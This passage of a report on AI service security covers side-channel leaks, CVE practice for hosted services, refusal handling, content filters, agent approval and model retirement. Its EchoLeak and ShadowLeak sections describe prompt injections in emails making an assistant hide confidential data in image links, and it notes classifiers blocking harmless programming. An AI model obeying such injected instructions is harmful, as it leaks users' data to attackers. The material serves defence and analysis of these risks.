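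They also tested three defences. Random padding cut the score from 97.5% to 92.9% on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini. Sending five tokens at a time cut it from 98.2% to 94.8% on OpenAI's version of the same model, but worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Adding fake packets cut it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubles or triples the traffic.

Microsoft's public summary, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes the risk on the company's own service as no longer practical after padding. A score of 92.9% can be consistent with that judgement, because small differences near the top of the scale matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main test, models with scores between 90% and 94% had a projected precision of at most 2.3% when the eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations, which means more than 40 false alarms for each correct one. Microsoft's judgement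 is reasonable for the attacks it tested, but padding doesn't remove the leak completely, because the timing still carries information.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had repaired their services by the end of August, and Mistral followed in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft put the padding in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral, like Cloudflare, used "p". Other providers declined to make a change or never responded. The researchers published in November. Users of an unrepaired service could protect themselves by using a VPN or turning off streaming, but only if they knew about the problem.

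### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, combined a prompt injection with faults in the software around the model. An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it might read the email along with the company's files. The instructions made Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's program then requested the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

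The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, who said Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. He said the process took five months, which he considered very long for a flaw like this. He said this was partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the final server-side fix to May. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

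The slow part of fixing EchoLeak was working out what to change, and delivering the fix probably accounted for little of the delay. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the company releases fixes for its cloud services as soon as they are ready and tested, without waiting for its monthly update day.

Copilot already had a filter to remove links to outside websites, but the filter missed one way of writing them. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing links of that type, and embedded images, from content that comes in from outside. Engineers can check a rule like that as they would any other code, but they can't guarantee that Copilot will never follow instructions in an email. Gruss and David C both trace that weakness to the mixing of instructions and data.

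Similar flaws are therefore likely to reappear with a different way of getting data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot take data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link, but less than a year later EchoLeak required no click.

### Vulnerability records when there is nothing to install

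EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a public catalogue of security flaws begun in 1999. Companies traditionally use CVE numbers to identify which of their computers need updates. Cloud companies saw little reason to publish records for flaws they had already fixed on their own servers, and security researchers complained about the secrecy. Amit Yoran, then head of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of rushing to patch a cloud flaw without disclosing it as critical, according to TechTarget.

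In June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would begin publishing CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers didn't need to act. New CVE programme rules encouraged this. Under these rules, a company should publish a record if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone else needs to act or assess their risk. The label "exclusively-hosted-service" marks flaws that need no customer action, so administrators can filter them out. Google Cloud later adopted a similar policy, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, and it still publishes such records. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported a critical flaw that Google had already fixed everywhere. The flaw could have let one customer take over another's code repositories.

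A record like this is useful mainly after the fact. A customer can learn that a service holding its data had a serious flaw, ask the provider what happened, and decide whether it has to inform anyone else. Other companies can check their own products for the same mistake. Gruss said that Aim hoped publication would make other vendors "wake up". If a provider publishes these records consistently, readers can also see over time how often its services have serious flaws and how long it takes to fix them.

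The format was designed for software with version numbers, and it fits hosted services badly. In the entry for the misrouted replies, GCVE lists dates in place of versions and counts every date before the repair as affected, so customers can't tell from it when the bug began. The EchoLeak entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has only a dash where the version should be, but it includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that there was no known exploitation of the flaw, which helps customers decide how urgently to investigate.

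The same entry lists two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score assumes that the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component and can alter some data, while the lower score assumes neither. For installable software, such a difference could change which update an administrator installs first, but here it could affect only how much effort a customer puts into looking for damage.

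### What customers may still have to do

In its bulletin about misrouted replies, Google said customers did not need to do anything "to prevent the unintended behavior from occurring". That assurance covers future replies, but not those already sent to the wrong customer.

A company that used Claude on Vertex AI that September had good reason to search its logs for answers that didn't match its requests, and to delete any that contained another customer's data. It also had to consider what its own missing answers might have revealed. If one contained a password or an access key, the company needed to replace it, because repairing the proxy would not undo the exposure. An application that acts on a model's output could also have carried out a command meant for someone else's system. Google published the bulletin on 21 October, four weeks after it discovered the bug. A customer who first learned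 of the bug then and kept logs for only two weeks would no longer have had those from September.

Attackers may also use a cloud flaw before the provider repairs it. Security Point Break (2026) cites a 2025 flaw in Power Pages, Microsoft's website-building service, that attackers were exploiting before Microsoft patched it. After such a patch, customers still need to look for intrusions and check their settings.

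Sometimes customers can't tell from their own logs whether anyone has used a flaw against them. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, resembled EchoLeak, but the stolen data left directly from OpenAI's servers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the request might then leave no trace in the user's browser or on the customer's computers. The customer would have to rely on OpenAI's records to find out.

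Even the provider may have no evidence of a Whisper Leak attack, because the eavesdropper only listens. Anyone who recorded a provider's replies before it added padding can still run a classifier on the recording, possibly a better one than existed when the recording was made.

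## Mitigations that integrators have to adopt

Google could repair its proxies for every customer, but each customer had to search its own logs for misdirected replies. Integrators also have work to do before anything goes wrong, because some protections work only if an integrator turns them on or writes code for them. Even a block that the provider enforces on its own servers can cause trouble in an application that isn't written to handle it.

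### When a blocked request looks like a success

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier blocks a request to one of the company's recent models, such as Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5.5, the API returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, rather than an error. The response has its `stop_reason` field set to "refusal", and another field usually gives the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the answer is empty.

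Suppose the hiring tool uses Fable 5 and the recruiter uploads the CV of a penetration tester, who lists the exploits he has written for clients. The classifier mistakes this for a request for help with hacking and blocks it. The tool's code checks only for HTTP errors:

```
response = send(request)
if response.status != 200:
    show("The service is unavailable. Please try again.")
else:
    show(response.text)
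```

The status is 200, so the tool displays the text of the answer. There is none, and the recruiter sees an empty page. Code that expects a score and counts a missing one as zero would do more damage, because the candidate would drop to the bottom of the list and nobody would know why. The corrected code looks for the refusal:

```
response = send(request)
if response.status != 200:
    show("The service is unavailable. Please try again.")
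elif response.stop_reason == "refusal":
    remove_partial_text()
    record_refusal(response)
    retry = send(request, model=fallback_model)
    if retry.status == 200 and retry.stop_reason != "refusal":
        show(retry.text)
    else:
        show("The tool could not assess this CV. Please read it yourself.")
else:
    show(response.text)
```

This version checks `stop_reason` rather than checking for empty text, because a classifier can also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text when this happens, but an application that checked only for empty text would present it as a complete assessment. The code also records the refusal, since a monitoring system that counts HTTP errors would miss it.

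The same mistake can distort safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes Inspect, a tool for testing AI models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a failed attempt. A tester could conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when a classifier had blocked the question. Inspect can turn refusals into visible errors, but testers have to switch this option on.

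Anthropic introduced this kind of response with its Claude 4 models in 2025 and told integrators that they had to write the message to the user themselves. They also had to remove or change the blocked message before continuing the conversation, or the refusals would go on. Microsoft says a filtered request on Azure may produce an HTTP 400 error or a response that gives "content_filter" as the reason it ended. Anthropic could start returning errors too, but that might break applications that already handle refusals correctly.

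### Retrying on another model

Another Claude model can often answer a request that a classifier has blocked. Integrators can arrange the retry in three ways, which in late 2026 compare as follows:

| | Server-side fallback | Software-kit middleware | Hand-written retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the integrator does | Adds a `fallbacks` setting to each request | Configures Anthropic's software development kit (SDK) once | Writes code to detect the refusal and send the request again |
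| Where it works | Anthropic's API and the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages, in beta | Any platform, through an Anthropic SDK | Any platform |
| Who chooses the second model | Anthropic, or the integrator, who can name up to three | Integrator | Integrator |
| Main limitation | Does not cover batch jobs or Claude Haiku 5.5 | The integrator has to keep the list of models current | Easy to leave out of some part of the application |

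With server-side fallback, the application sends one request and gets one answer, and Anthropic's servers handle the retry. Middleware, which is code that sits between the application and the API, handles the retry on the integrator's side, but the integrator doesn't have to write the retry code.

The choice depends partly on the platform. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* notes that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud (presumably the version of Claude that Google manages) reject the label that turns on server-side fallback. Inspect ignores its own fallback setting on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure and displays a warning. A team that moves an application from Anthropic's API to Bedrock may therefore have to replace its retry mechanism.

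If an integrator sets `fallbacks` to "default", Anthropic chooses the fallback model according to the policy area of the refusal. Anthropic keeps these choices on its servers, so once integrators have opted in, it can change the fallback for a given kind of refusal without any change to their code.

Using "default" instead of naming a fallback model is useful because the recommendations change. UK AISI's documentation lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5, while Anthropic also lists Opus 5. Anthropic probably added Opus 5 after UK AISI wrote its page. An application that names Opus 4.8 will keep using it until somebody edits the code. Some integrators will prefer this because they have tested the model they named. With "default", they have to check the response to find out which model answered.

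Some refusals have no recommended fallback. For example, if a prompt asks the model to write out its internal reasoning, Anthropic advises changing the prompt. Even when there is a fallback, the user still gets the refusal if the fallback model has reached its rate limit, so integrators need enough capacity on that model to handle the refusals they expect.

An agent's tools can also make their own calls to the model, which don't inherit the fallback setting. Batch jobs, in which an application submits many requests for later processing, need a separate retry. The API labels a refused item in a batch "succeeded". Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert for any gap between them.

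### What a refusal costs

Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output if the request involves biology, the development of competing AI models or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it measured few false positives in these areas as of September 2026. It does not charge for early cybersecurity refusals, which fits with its admission that its cybersecurity classifiers block a good deal of harmless programming.

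If a classifier stops an answer partway, Anthropic charges for the input and the output so far, whatever the policy area, and the retry costs extra. For the penetration tester's CV, the integrator would pay only for the second model's answer. If a virologist's CV triggered a biology refusal, the integrator would also pay Fable 5's rate for the input. Both refusals would count against the Fable 5 rate limit.

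Switching to a fallback model also adds a cost in long conversations. A provider can cache the processed text of a conversation so that the model need not process it again with every message. Each model has its own cache, so the fallback model has to start a new one, and writing to a cache costs more than reading from it. Anthropic refunds the difference through a "fallback credit". Server-side fallback and the middleware claim it automatically, but hand-written code has to send back a token within five minutes, with the same prompt. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* notes that the retry still works without the credit, so an integrator who gets this wrong loses only the refund.

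### Content filters on cloud platforms

Cloud platforms offer their own filters, and customers decide how to use many of them. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of its Foundry platform, sets out the defaults for OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft checks prompts and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks anything it rates medium or high. Any customer can change these thresholds, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off.

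Azure also has a filter for jailbreaks, which is on by default, and one for prompt injections hidden in documents, which is off by default. If the hiring tool ran on Azure with the default settings, Microsoft would check whether the recruiter was attempting a jailbreak but would not run the filter designed to find a candidate's hidden instructions. Microsoft could not switch that filter on for everyone, because it requires the application to mark which parts of the request are documents, and only the integrator can reliably do that.

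The defaults also depend on the model. In documentation from May 2026, Microsoft told customers that Foundry provided no built-in content filtering for Claude models and that they should configure it themselves. An integrator who switched from an OpenAI model to Claude would therefore not get Azure's usual filters by default, though Anthropic's own safeguards may still stop some requests.

According to Microsoft, an agent with no guardrail of its own inherits its model's. But if an integrator assigns the agent a custom guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the model's. A team could therefore set strict filters on a model and then lose them by giving the agent a narrower set. Microsoft can also scan the requests an agent sends to its tools and the material that comes back, but only if the integrator has configured those checks.

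Companies with many AWS accounts used to configure Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails separately for each one. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) introduced a policy that applies one guardrail to every model request from all of a company's accounts. Teams can add stricter rules for their own applications, and Bedrock enforces both sets of rules. AWS says Guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, but a customer's actual rate could be lower.

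This lets a company's administrator do for its own teams what a provider does for all its users. A single change reaches every team, including those that have never thought about guardrails, so a mistake affects them all. AWS warns that every Bedrock request the policy covers will fail if the policy contains an incorrect guardrail identifier. Failed requests are at least safer than unchecked ones, and people will notice them immediately.

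### Separate moderation services

An integrator can also send prompts and answers to a moderation service, which checks them independently of the model. Microsoft sells one called Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* explains that certain deployments include filters by default when the integrator calls them through Microsoft's Model Inference API. If the integrator uses a different API to reach the same model, there is no filtering unless they add the moderation service themselves.

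Other software companies build Azure AI Content Safety into their products, and their customers may then have to decide whether to turn it on. *May 2026* (2026), from the office automation company UiPath, announced new guardrails based on the service. Customers could enable these in each agent's settings, so a company might have to turn them on separately for every agent it runs.

MuleSoft, whose software connects business applications, offers a policy that sends messages between agents to Microsoft's service. By default, the policy checks every message. Customers can lower the rate to a share of sessions, such as half, or to zero, which switches moderation off. Checking fewer sessions presumably saves time and money, and may be enough to measure how common a problem is. But the policy protects only the sessions it checks, and an attacker who can start new sessions has a good chance of getting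 an unchecked one.

### Identifying users and limiting agents

OpenAI's safety identifiers also depend on integrators to send them. If the hiring tool doesn't, every company that uses it could lose access to the model because of one recruiter's misuse.

Against prompt injection, the integrator can limit what the agent can do, which is the kind of safeguard David C trusts most. Suppose the hiring tool can read CVs, move candidates to the interview stage and send emails. If its only job is to score CVs, the integrator can remove the last two abilities. Hidden text in a CV might still produce an undeserved score, but it couldn't make the tool email the recruiter's files to a stranger.

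If the agent needs a risky ability, the integrator can require a person to approve each use of it. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, according to Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, citing the same research, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval about 20% of the time, and that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions.

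Resilient Cyber also reports an approval rate of 93%, but that figure doesn't separate harmful actions from the rest. If only one action in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of all proposed actions. The rate would show that approval fails as a safeguard only if people also approved most of the harmful actions. Still, someone who approves almost everything for hours may well stop reading the requests.

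People who approve fewer actions individually do not necessarily pay less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the tool more often. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. This is reasonable when a user can undo a mistake, but less so when the tool emails confidential files, because the email has already been sent by the time anyone interrupts. An integrator can reduce the problem by asking for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse, so that people see fewer requests and have more reason to read them.

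### Updating software on users' machines

Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, while the model runs on a server. Anthropic can therefore repair the model's classifiers centrally, but to fix the program it has to get a new version onto each machine. *Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in the program that illustrate this.

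All three flaws involved settings that Claude Code read from files inside a software project. Developers often download other people's projects, so an attacker could put malicious settings in one and wait for someone to open it. Two of the flaws let the attacker run commands on the developer's computer. The third sent the developer's API key to the attacker before the developer had said whether to trust the project.

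| Flaw | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed | Days to fix | First public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in the project's settings ran without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 36 | 29 August 2025 |
| Settings bypassed the approval needed to start connectors, programs that link Claude Code to other tools | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 19 | 3 October 2025 |
| Claude Code sent the API key to an address chosen by the attacker | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 61 | 21 January 2026 |

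Anthropic fixed the third flaw by making Claude Code wait for the developer's approval before it sends any request. Anthropic could not have fixed this on its servers, because the key went straight from the developer's computer to the attacker's. AhnLab's *Anthropics Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-21852)* lists every version before 2.0.65 as affected. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key gave access to files a whole team shared in Anthropic's cloud workspace, so an outdated copy could also harm colleagues who had updated theirs.

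How a fix reaches developers depends on how they installed Claude Code. Copies from Anthropic's installer update automatically unless the user has delayed or disabled updates. People who used Homebrew, an installation tool for Macs, have to run an update command. Even then, Anthropic says, Homebrew's default package is typically about a week behind the newest release. Some Linux installations also need a manual update because updating them requires administrator rights.

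Later security notices for Claude Code make the same distinction. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026), a February entry on a way to bypass file-writing restrictions, states that users with standard automatic updates had already received the fix and advises everyone else to update. GitLab gives the same advice for another flaw, which let malicious code run outside the sandbox meant to contain it.

Pik (2026), writing for the security company Backslash, argues that the people left exposed are often the careful ones, such as teams that stay on one version or schedule their updates. These teams have good reasons to do so, since an automatic update can break their work. Pik also complains that the only notice they get is a line in the changelog. Anthropic did publish an advisory or a CVE record for each of the three flaws Check Point reported, but teams still had to be looking for it.

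When Claude Code updates through one of these installation tools, the update changes only Claude Code, not the connectors a user has installed from other developers. If one of those connectors has a flaw, its developer has to fix it, and the user may have to install the new version. For instance, Anthropic's fix to the approval step could stop a malicious connector from starting without permission, but it could not fix a bug in a connector the user had already approved.

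### Defaults and adoption

A safety filter that is on by default will usually protect more applications than one that integrators have to turn on. On a hypothetical platform with 10,000 integrators, where only one in ten ever changes the filter's setting, at least 9,000 would have the filter if it starts on and at most 1,000 if it starts off. Many real integrators presumably never look at most of the settings available to them.

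Some defaults are easier to turn off than others. On Azure, a customer needs Microsoft's approval to turn off the filter for violent content but can turn off the jailbreak filter without it. Claude Code's users can turn on automatic approval of actions at any time, and the Anthropic study suggests that many do so as they gain experience. But even users with 750 sessions used full automatic approval only a little over 40% of the time, so the default still had some effect the rest of the time.

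These figures measure how often people remove a safeguard. There seem to be no comparable public figures for how many integrators add one, for example by handling refusals correctly, turning on Azure's filter for hidden instructions or sending OpenAI's safety identifiers. There also seem to be none for the share of Claude Code users who were running a repaired version when the flaws Check Point reported became public. Providers can probably count some of these, since settings and identifiers arrive with each request. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell how many people an available mitigation protects.

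Providers cannot turn every mitigation on by default. An automatic fallback to another model would be convenient in the hiring tool, but it could spoil a test of Fable 5 if the other model answered some of the questions. Only the integrator knows which actions in its application are risky enough to require a person's approval. In these cases, a provider can make the safer choice easy and warn integrators who haven't made it, but the integrator still has to act.

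| Mitigation | Who must act | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of Claude's refusals | Integrator | Users may see blank or incomplete answers, and the application may record a refusal as a failure |
| Fallback to another Claude model through the API | Integrator, once for each part of the application that sends requests | The refusal stands |
| Azure's standard content and jailbreak filters for OpenAI models | Nobody, because they are on by default | The filters run at Microsoft's default settings |
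| Azure's filter for instructions hidden in documents | Integrator, who must turn it on and mark the documents | Azure does not run this check |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Each account's staff, or an administrator for the whole company | Only the safeguards of the model and its provider apply |
| Separate moderation service | Integrator, or the customer where a product makes it optional | The application does without the extra check |
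| OpenAI's end-user identifiers | Integrator | OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to a model over one person's misuse |
| Limits on an agent's tools and permissions | Integrator, or whoever configures the agent | A successful prompt injection can use every ability the agent has |
| Human approval of risky actions | Integrator, who builds it in, and users, who must read the requests | Claude Code asks by default; an application without an approval step acts at once |
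| Updates to Claude Code | Nobody with standard automatic updates; otherwise the user or an administrator | Manually updated copies keep known flaws |
| Updates to separately installed connectors | The connector's developer, and often the user | The flaw remains even if Claude Code is up to date |

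## Old versions, several platforms and self-hosted copies

An old copy of Claude Code stays on a developer's machine until someone updates it. Hosted models can also be out of date, even though their providers run them. A provider usually keeps several versions in service, cloud platforms update on their own schedules, and integrators choose which version to call. Different users may therefore have different versions and safeguards at the same time, which is known as version fragmentation. Fragmentation is greater among open-weight models because nobody controls all the copies.

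### What reaches a pinned application

An application pinned to an older model snapshot does not benefit from the safety training in a newer model. For example, an application that keeps calling GPT-5.6 Sol does not get GPT-6 Astra's better resistance to cybersecurity jailbreaks, although OpenAI can still improve the classifiers around Sol.

An alias can bring new weights without any work by the integrator, though not always immediately. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, according to the company's *Models overview*. Anthropic recommended aliases for experiments and dated snapshots for finished products. Integrators who used dated snapshots got predictable behaviour but no automatic fixes to the weights.

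They may have lost little by not using the alias `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which only ever points to a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and so would never move an application to Sonnet 5 and its newer safety training. The alias can't move unless Anthropic releases a second snapshot of the same model, which has been rare. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists two dated snapshots for only one model from Claude 3 onwards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's `gemini-flash-latest` instead moves to each new release of Gemini Flash, even a preview or experimental one, so it brings new training sooner but with less certainty about how the model will behave.

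### What the companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer versions that are meant to stay the same, but they make different promises about how long a version will last:

| Company | What stays fixed | What can move | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots | Undated names such as `gpt-4o` | At least six months for most models, three for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews |
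| Anthropic | The weights and configuration behind every model identifier | Undated names from before the 4.6 generation | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
| Google (Gemini API) | Stable models, which "usually don't change" | Names ending in `latest`, after two weeks' notice by email | At least two weeks for previews; advance notice of no stated length for stable models |
| Microsoft (Azure) | The weights of generally available models | Deployments that the customer has set to upgrade automatically | Retirement date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before |

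Google makes the weakest promise about weights, since "usually" allows exceptions. Integrators also can't always tell from its model names whether an application is pinned to a version. On Vertex AI, `gemini-2.0-flash` was an alias for a numbered version, `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, while Google lists `gemini-2.5-flash` as both the alias and the version it points to.

These notice periods are not guaranteed. OpenAI's policy allows it to retire a model sooner if safety or compliance requires it. OpenAI also lists several snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027. Those three months are half the notice its policy promises for generally available models, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. The dates in Google's *Gemini deprecations* are the earliest on which a model might be retired. A model can also be suspended suddenly,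 whatever its notice period, as Claude Fable 5 was in June 2026.

### Azure's automatic upgrades

Azure comes closest to a server-side fix for old weights. An application on Azure calls a deployment, a named installation of a model in the customer's account, and Microsoft can change the version behind that name. Microsoft offers three settings for standard deployments. Provisioned deployments, for which a customer reserves computing capacity, have no automatic upgrades:

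| Type of deployment | When Microsoft adopts a new default version | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, set to upgrade to each new default | Moves to the new version | Moves to the current default |
| Standard, set to upgrade on expiry | Stays on the old version | Moves to the next available version |
| Standard, opted out | Stays on the old version | Stops working |
| Provisioned | Stays on the old version | Stops working unless the customer has already migrated |

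The first setting delivers retrained weights soonest. With the second, an application could run on the same weights for up to 18 months. Customers who opt out never get new weights automatically, and they eventually lose access to the old ones.

An automatic upgrade can be a large change. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and upgraded standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1. As part of the upgrade, Microsoft made GPT-5.1 available as a standard deployment for the first time, in eight regions. Before then, customers could test it only through another deployment type, such as Global Standard, which can process requests outside the customer's region. A company that has to keep its data in one region might not have been able to test GPT-5.1 with real requests.

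Such an upgrade could make the hiring tool less likely to follow hidden instructions in a CV, but it could also change how the model scores every candidate. Microsoft promises at least two weeks' notice before it changes a default version, but a small team may need longer to check whether the scores are still fair.

### How many applications leave the model unpinned

Two studies of open-source software give a rough idea of how common unpinned models are. Both cover "code smells", coding habits that are not bugs but tend to cause trouble later. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found unpinned model names in 72 of 200 projects (36%). A larger study by the same group, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), found them in 381 of 692 (55%). The higher percentage doesn't establish that the habit is spreading,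 because the samples differed and the researchers had extended their detection tool between the studies.

In a sample of files checked by hand for the second study, about 87% of the tool's warnings were correct, and it caught about 86% of the cases of unpinned models. It reads one file at a time, so it can make mistakes when an application sets the model name in one file and sends the request from another.

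Deciding what counts as unpinned is harder, because newer undated names from Anthropic, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, also refer to fixed snapshots. A tool that only looked for dates would wrongly count them as unpinned. A project also counts as affected if it has even one unpinned name in a minor feature.

Both studies treat an unpinned model name as a fault, because the model's behaviour can change when the code hasn't, and nobody can later reproduce an old result. They recommend naming a fixed version and planning each upgrade. This is sound advice for reliability, but it makes integrators responsible for watching for safer versions, and there is good evidence that many do not even watch for retirements.

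### How late integrators migrate

When a provider retires a model, every request to it fails, so applications that use it have to switch to another model or stop working. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a September preprint from Myongji University, measures how promptly developers switch.

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project) that mentioned both a retired model and a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim then compared these with the retirement dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published, and could link 5,139 commits to an official retirement. Of those, 3,933 concerned models or interfaces that the provider had already shut down.

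Of those 3,933 commits, 72% came after the shutdown date. But keyword searches pick up a lot of irrelevant changes, such as updates to a list of models, so two graduate researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits. Only 62% were real migrations away from the retired model, and the proportion was lower among commits made before the shutdown. In a simplified version of Kim's correction,

corrected late share = 0.72a / (0.72a + 0.28b),

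where a is the proportion of late commits that are real migrations and b is the same proportion for early ones. If late commits are about 1.8 times as likely to be real, the result is 82%. That is Kim's estimate, with a margin of roughly two or three percentage points.

The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the late migrations, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 55% within three months. Popular projects were no quicker than obscure ones. Projects that had been through an earlier retirement were just as likely to be late the next time, though there were only 85 of them.

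Kim's abstract says these late migrations came after the application "had started failing", which is a stronger claim than his data support. The two researchers classed 40% of the late migrations as repairs to a working product and 14% as tidying. The other 45% were planned changes whose descriptions mentioned no failure. Some of those applications may not have been in use, or their developers may not have mentioned the problem.

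In about 8% of real migrations, the failure was hard to notice because the application had hidden the error, for instance by showing an apology or returning an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A hidden error would be worse in an application that used a model to screen messages for threats and treated an error as "no threat found", because retiring the model would switch off the safeguard without anyone noticing.

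### Does longer notice help?

Kim's most striking comparison is between Anthropic, which gave 60 to 114 days' notice and saw 89% of migrations come late, and OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice and saw only 13%. The Assistants API was an interface for building applications, not a model, and Kim points out that developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead. The other retirements fit the pattern less neatly. These are some of them, before the correction for irrelevant commits:

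| Retired model or interface | Days of notice | Commits | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 with vision, preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim fitted a statistical model to the individual commits and estimated that doubling the notice went with about 60% lower odds of a late migration. The Assistants API seems to account for much of this result. In the five OpenAI retirements he lists with roughly six to eight months' notice, about 78% of commits came late, compared with 86% for Anthropic's much shorter notices. When Kim compared whole retirements instead of commits, the link was weaker and could plausibly have been chance (p = 0.06, from 13 retirements). A year's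 notice may well help, but there is little evidence that six months is much better than two.

Short notice produced more emergencies. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in an average week of the previous two months. For the Assistants API, the rate about doubled. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers moved away from it at a fairly steady rate before and after both dates, perhaps because they had no reason to treat a movable date as a deadline.

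### What slows the change

Migrating to a new model usually takes little work. Where an application only sends prompts to a model, the median migration added six lines of code. But 94% of migrations involved editing the program, because developers had written the model's name into the code. If they had kept the name in a separate settings file, most of these migrations would have taken one line. Applications that used a fine-tuned model needed a median of 693 new lines, because developers can't simply transfer the extra training to a new model.

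Some developers use an abstraction layer, software that makes it easier for an application to switch between models. It made migrations smaller for complex applications, but 70% of them still came late, so the main obstacle is probably developers not tracking retirement dates. Kim found several cases in which a developer learned of a retirement only from the error message, and he notes that a provider's email may go to a contractor who set up the account and has since left. He suggests putting a warning in the API's responses, where the running application could detect it. OpenAI and Microsoft already let programs look up a model's shutdown date, but an integrator has to write code that checks it.

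Kim's study has important limits. He is its only author, and the people who checked the sample came from his own group. It covers only public code, and companies may maintain private products better or worse. It misses developers who upgraded early without naming the old model, which inflates the late share. It also misses abandoned applications that nobody repaired, which lowers that share.

Retiring a model breaks the applications that use it, so even inattentive developers eventually have a reason to act. But a pinned model with a known weakness keeps answering normally, and the integrator may never see the attacks. If most developers change models only after the old one stops working, they will probably be even slower to adopt a safer snapshot that they can ignore.

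### Retirement as a forced security upgrade

When a weakness is in the weights, publishing a safer snapshot leaves the old model open to attack, but retiring the old model means nobody can attack it through that provider after the shutdown date. Most applications then move to another model from the same provider. Only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to a different provider. The hiring tool pinned to `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` would have to move by 30 November 2026, the retirement date Anthropic announced two months earlier. The model's undated alias retires on the same day.

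Retirement is a slow security measure, however. The hiring tool's snapshot dates from September 2025, so it would have been available for 14 months before retirement. Providers also retire models for reasons other than safety. Anthropic says it currently does so to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI and Microsoft can shorten the notice period when a model turns out to be unsafe, which Microsoft calls an emergency retirement. Doing this often would close flaws sooner but cause more outages for integrators who don't migrate until a model stops working.

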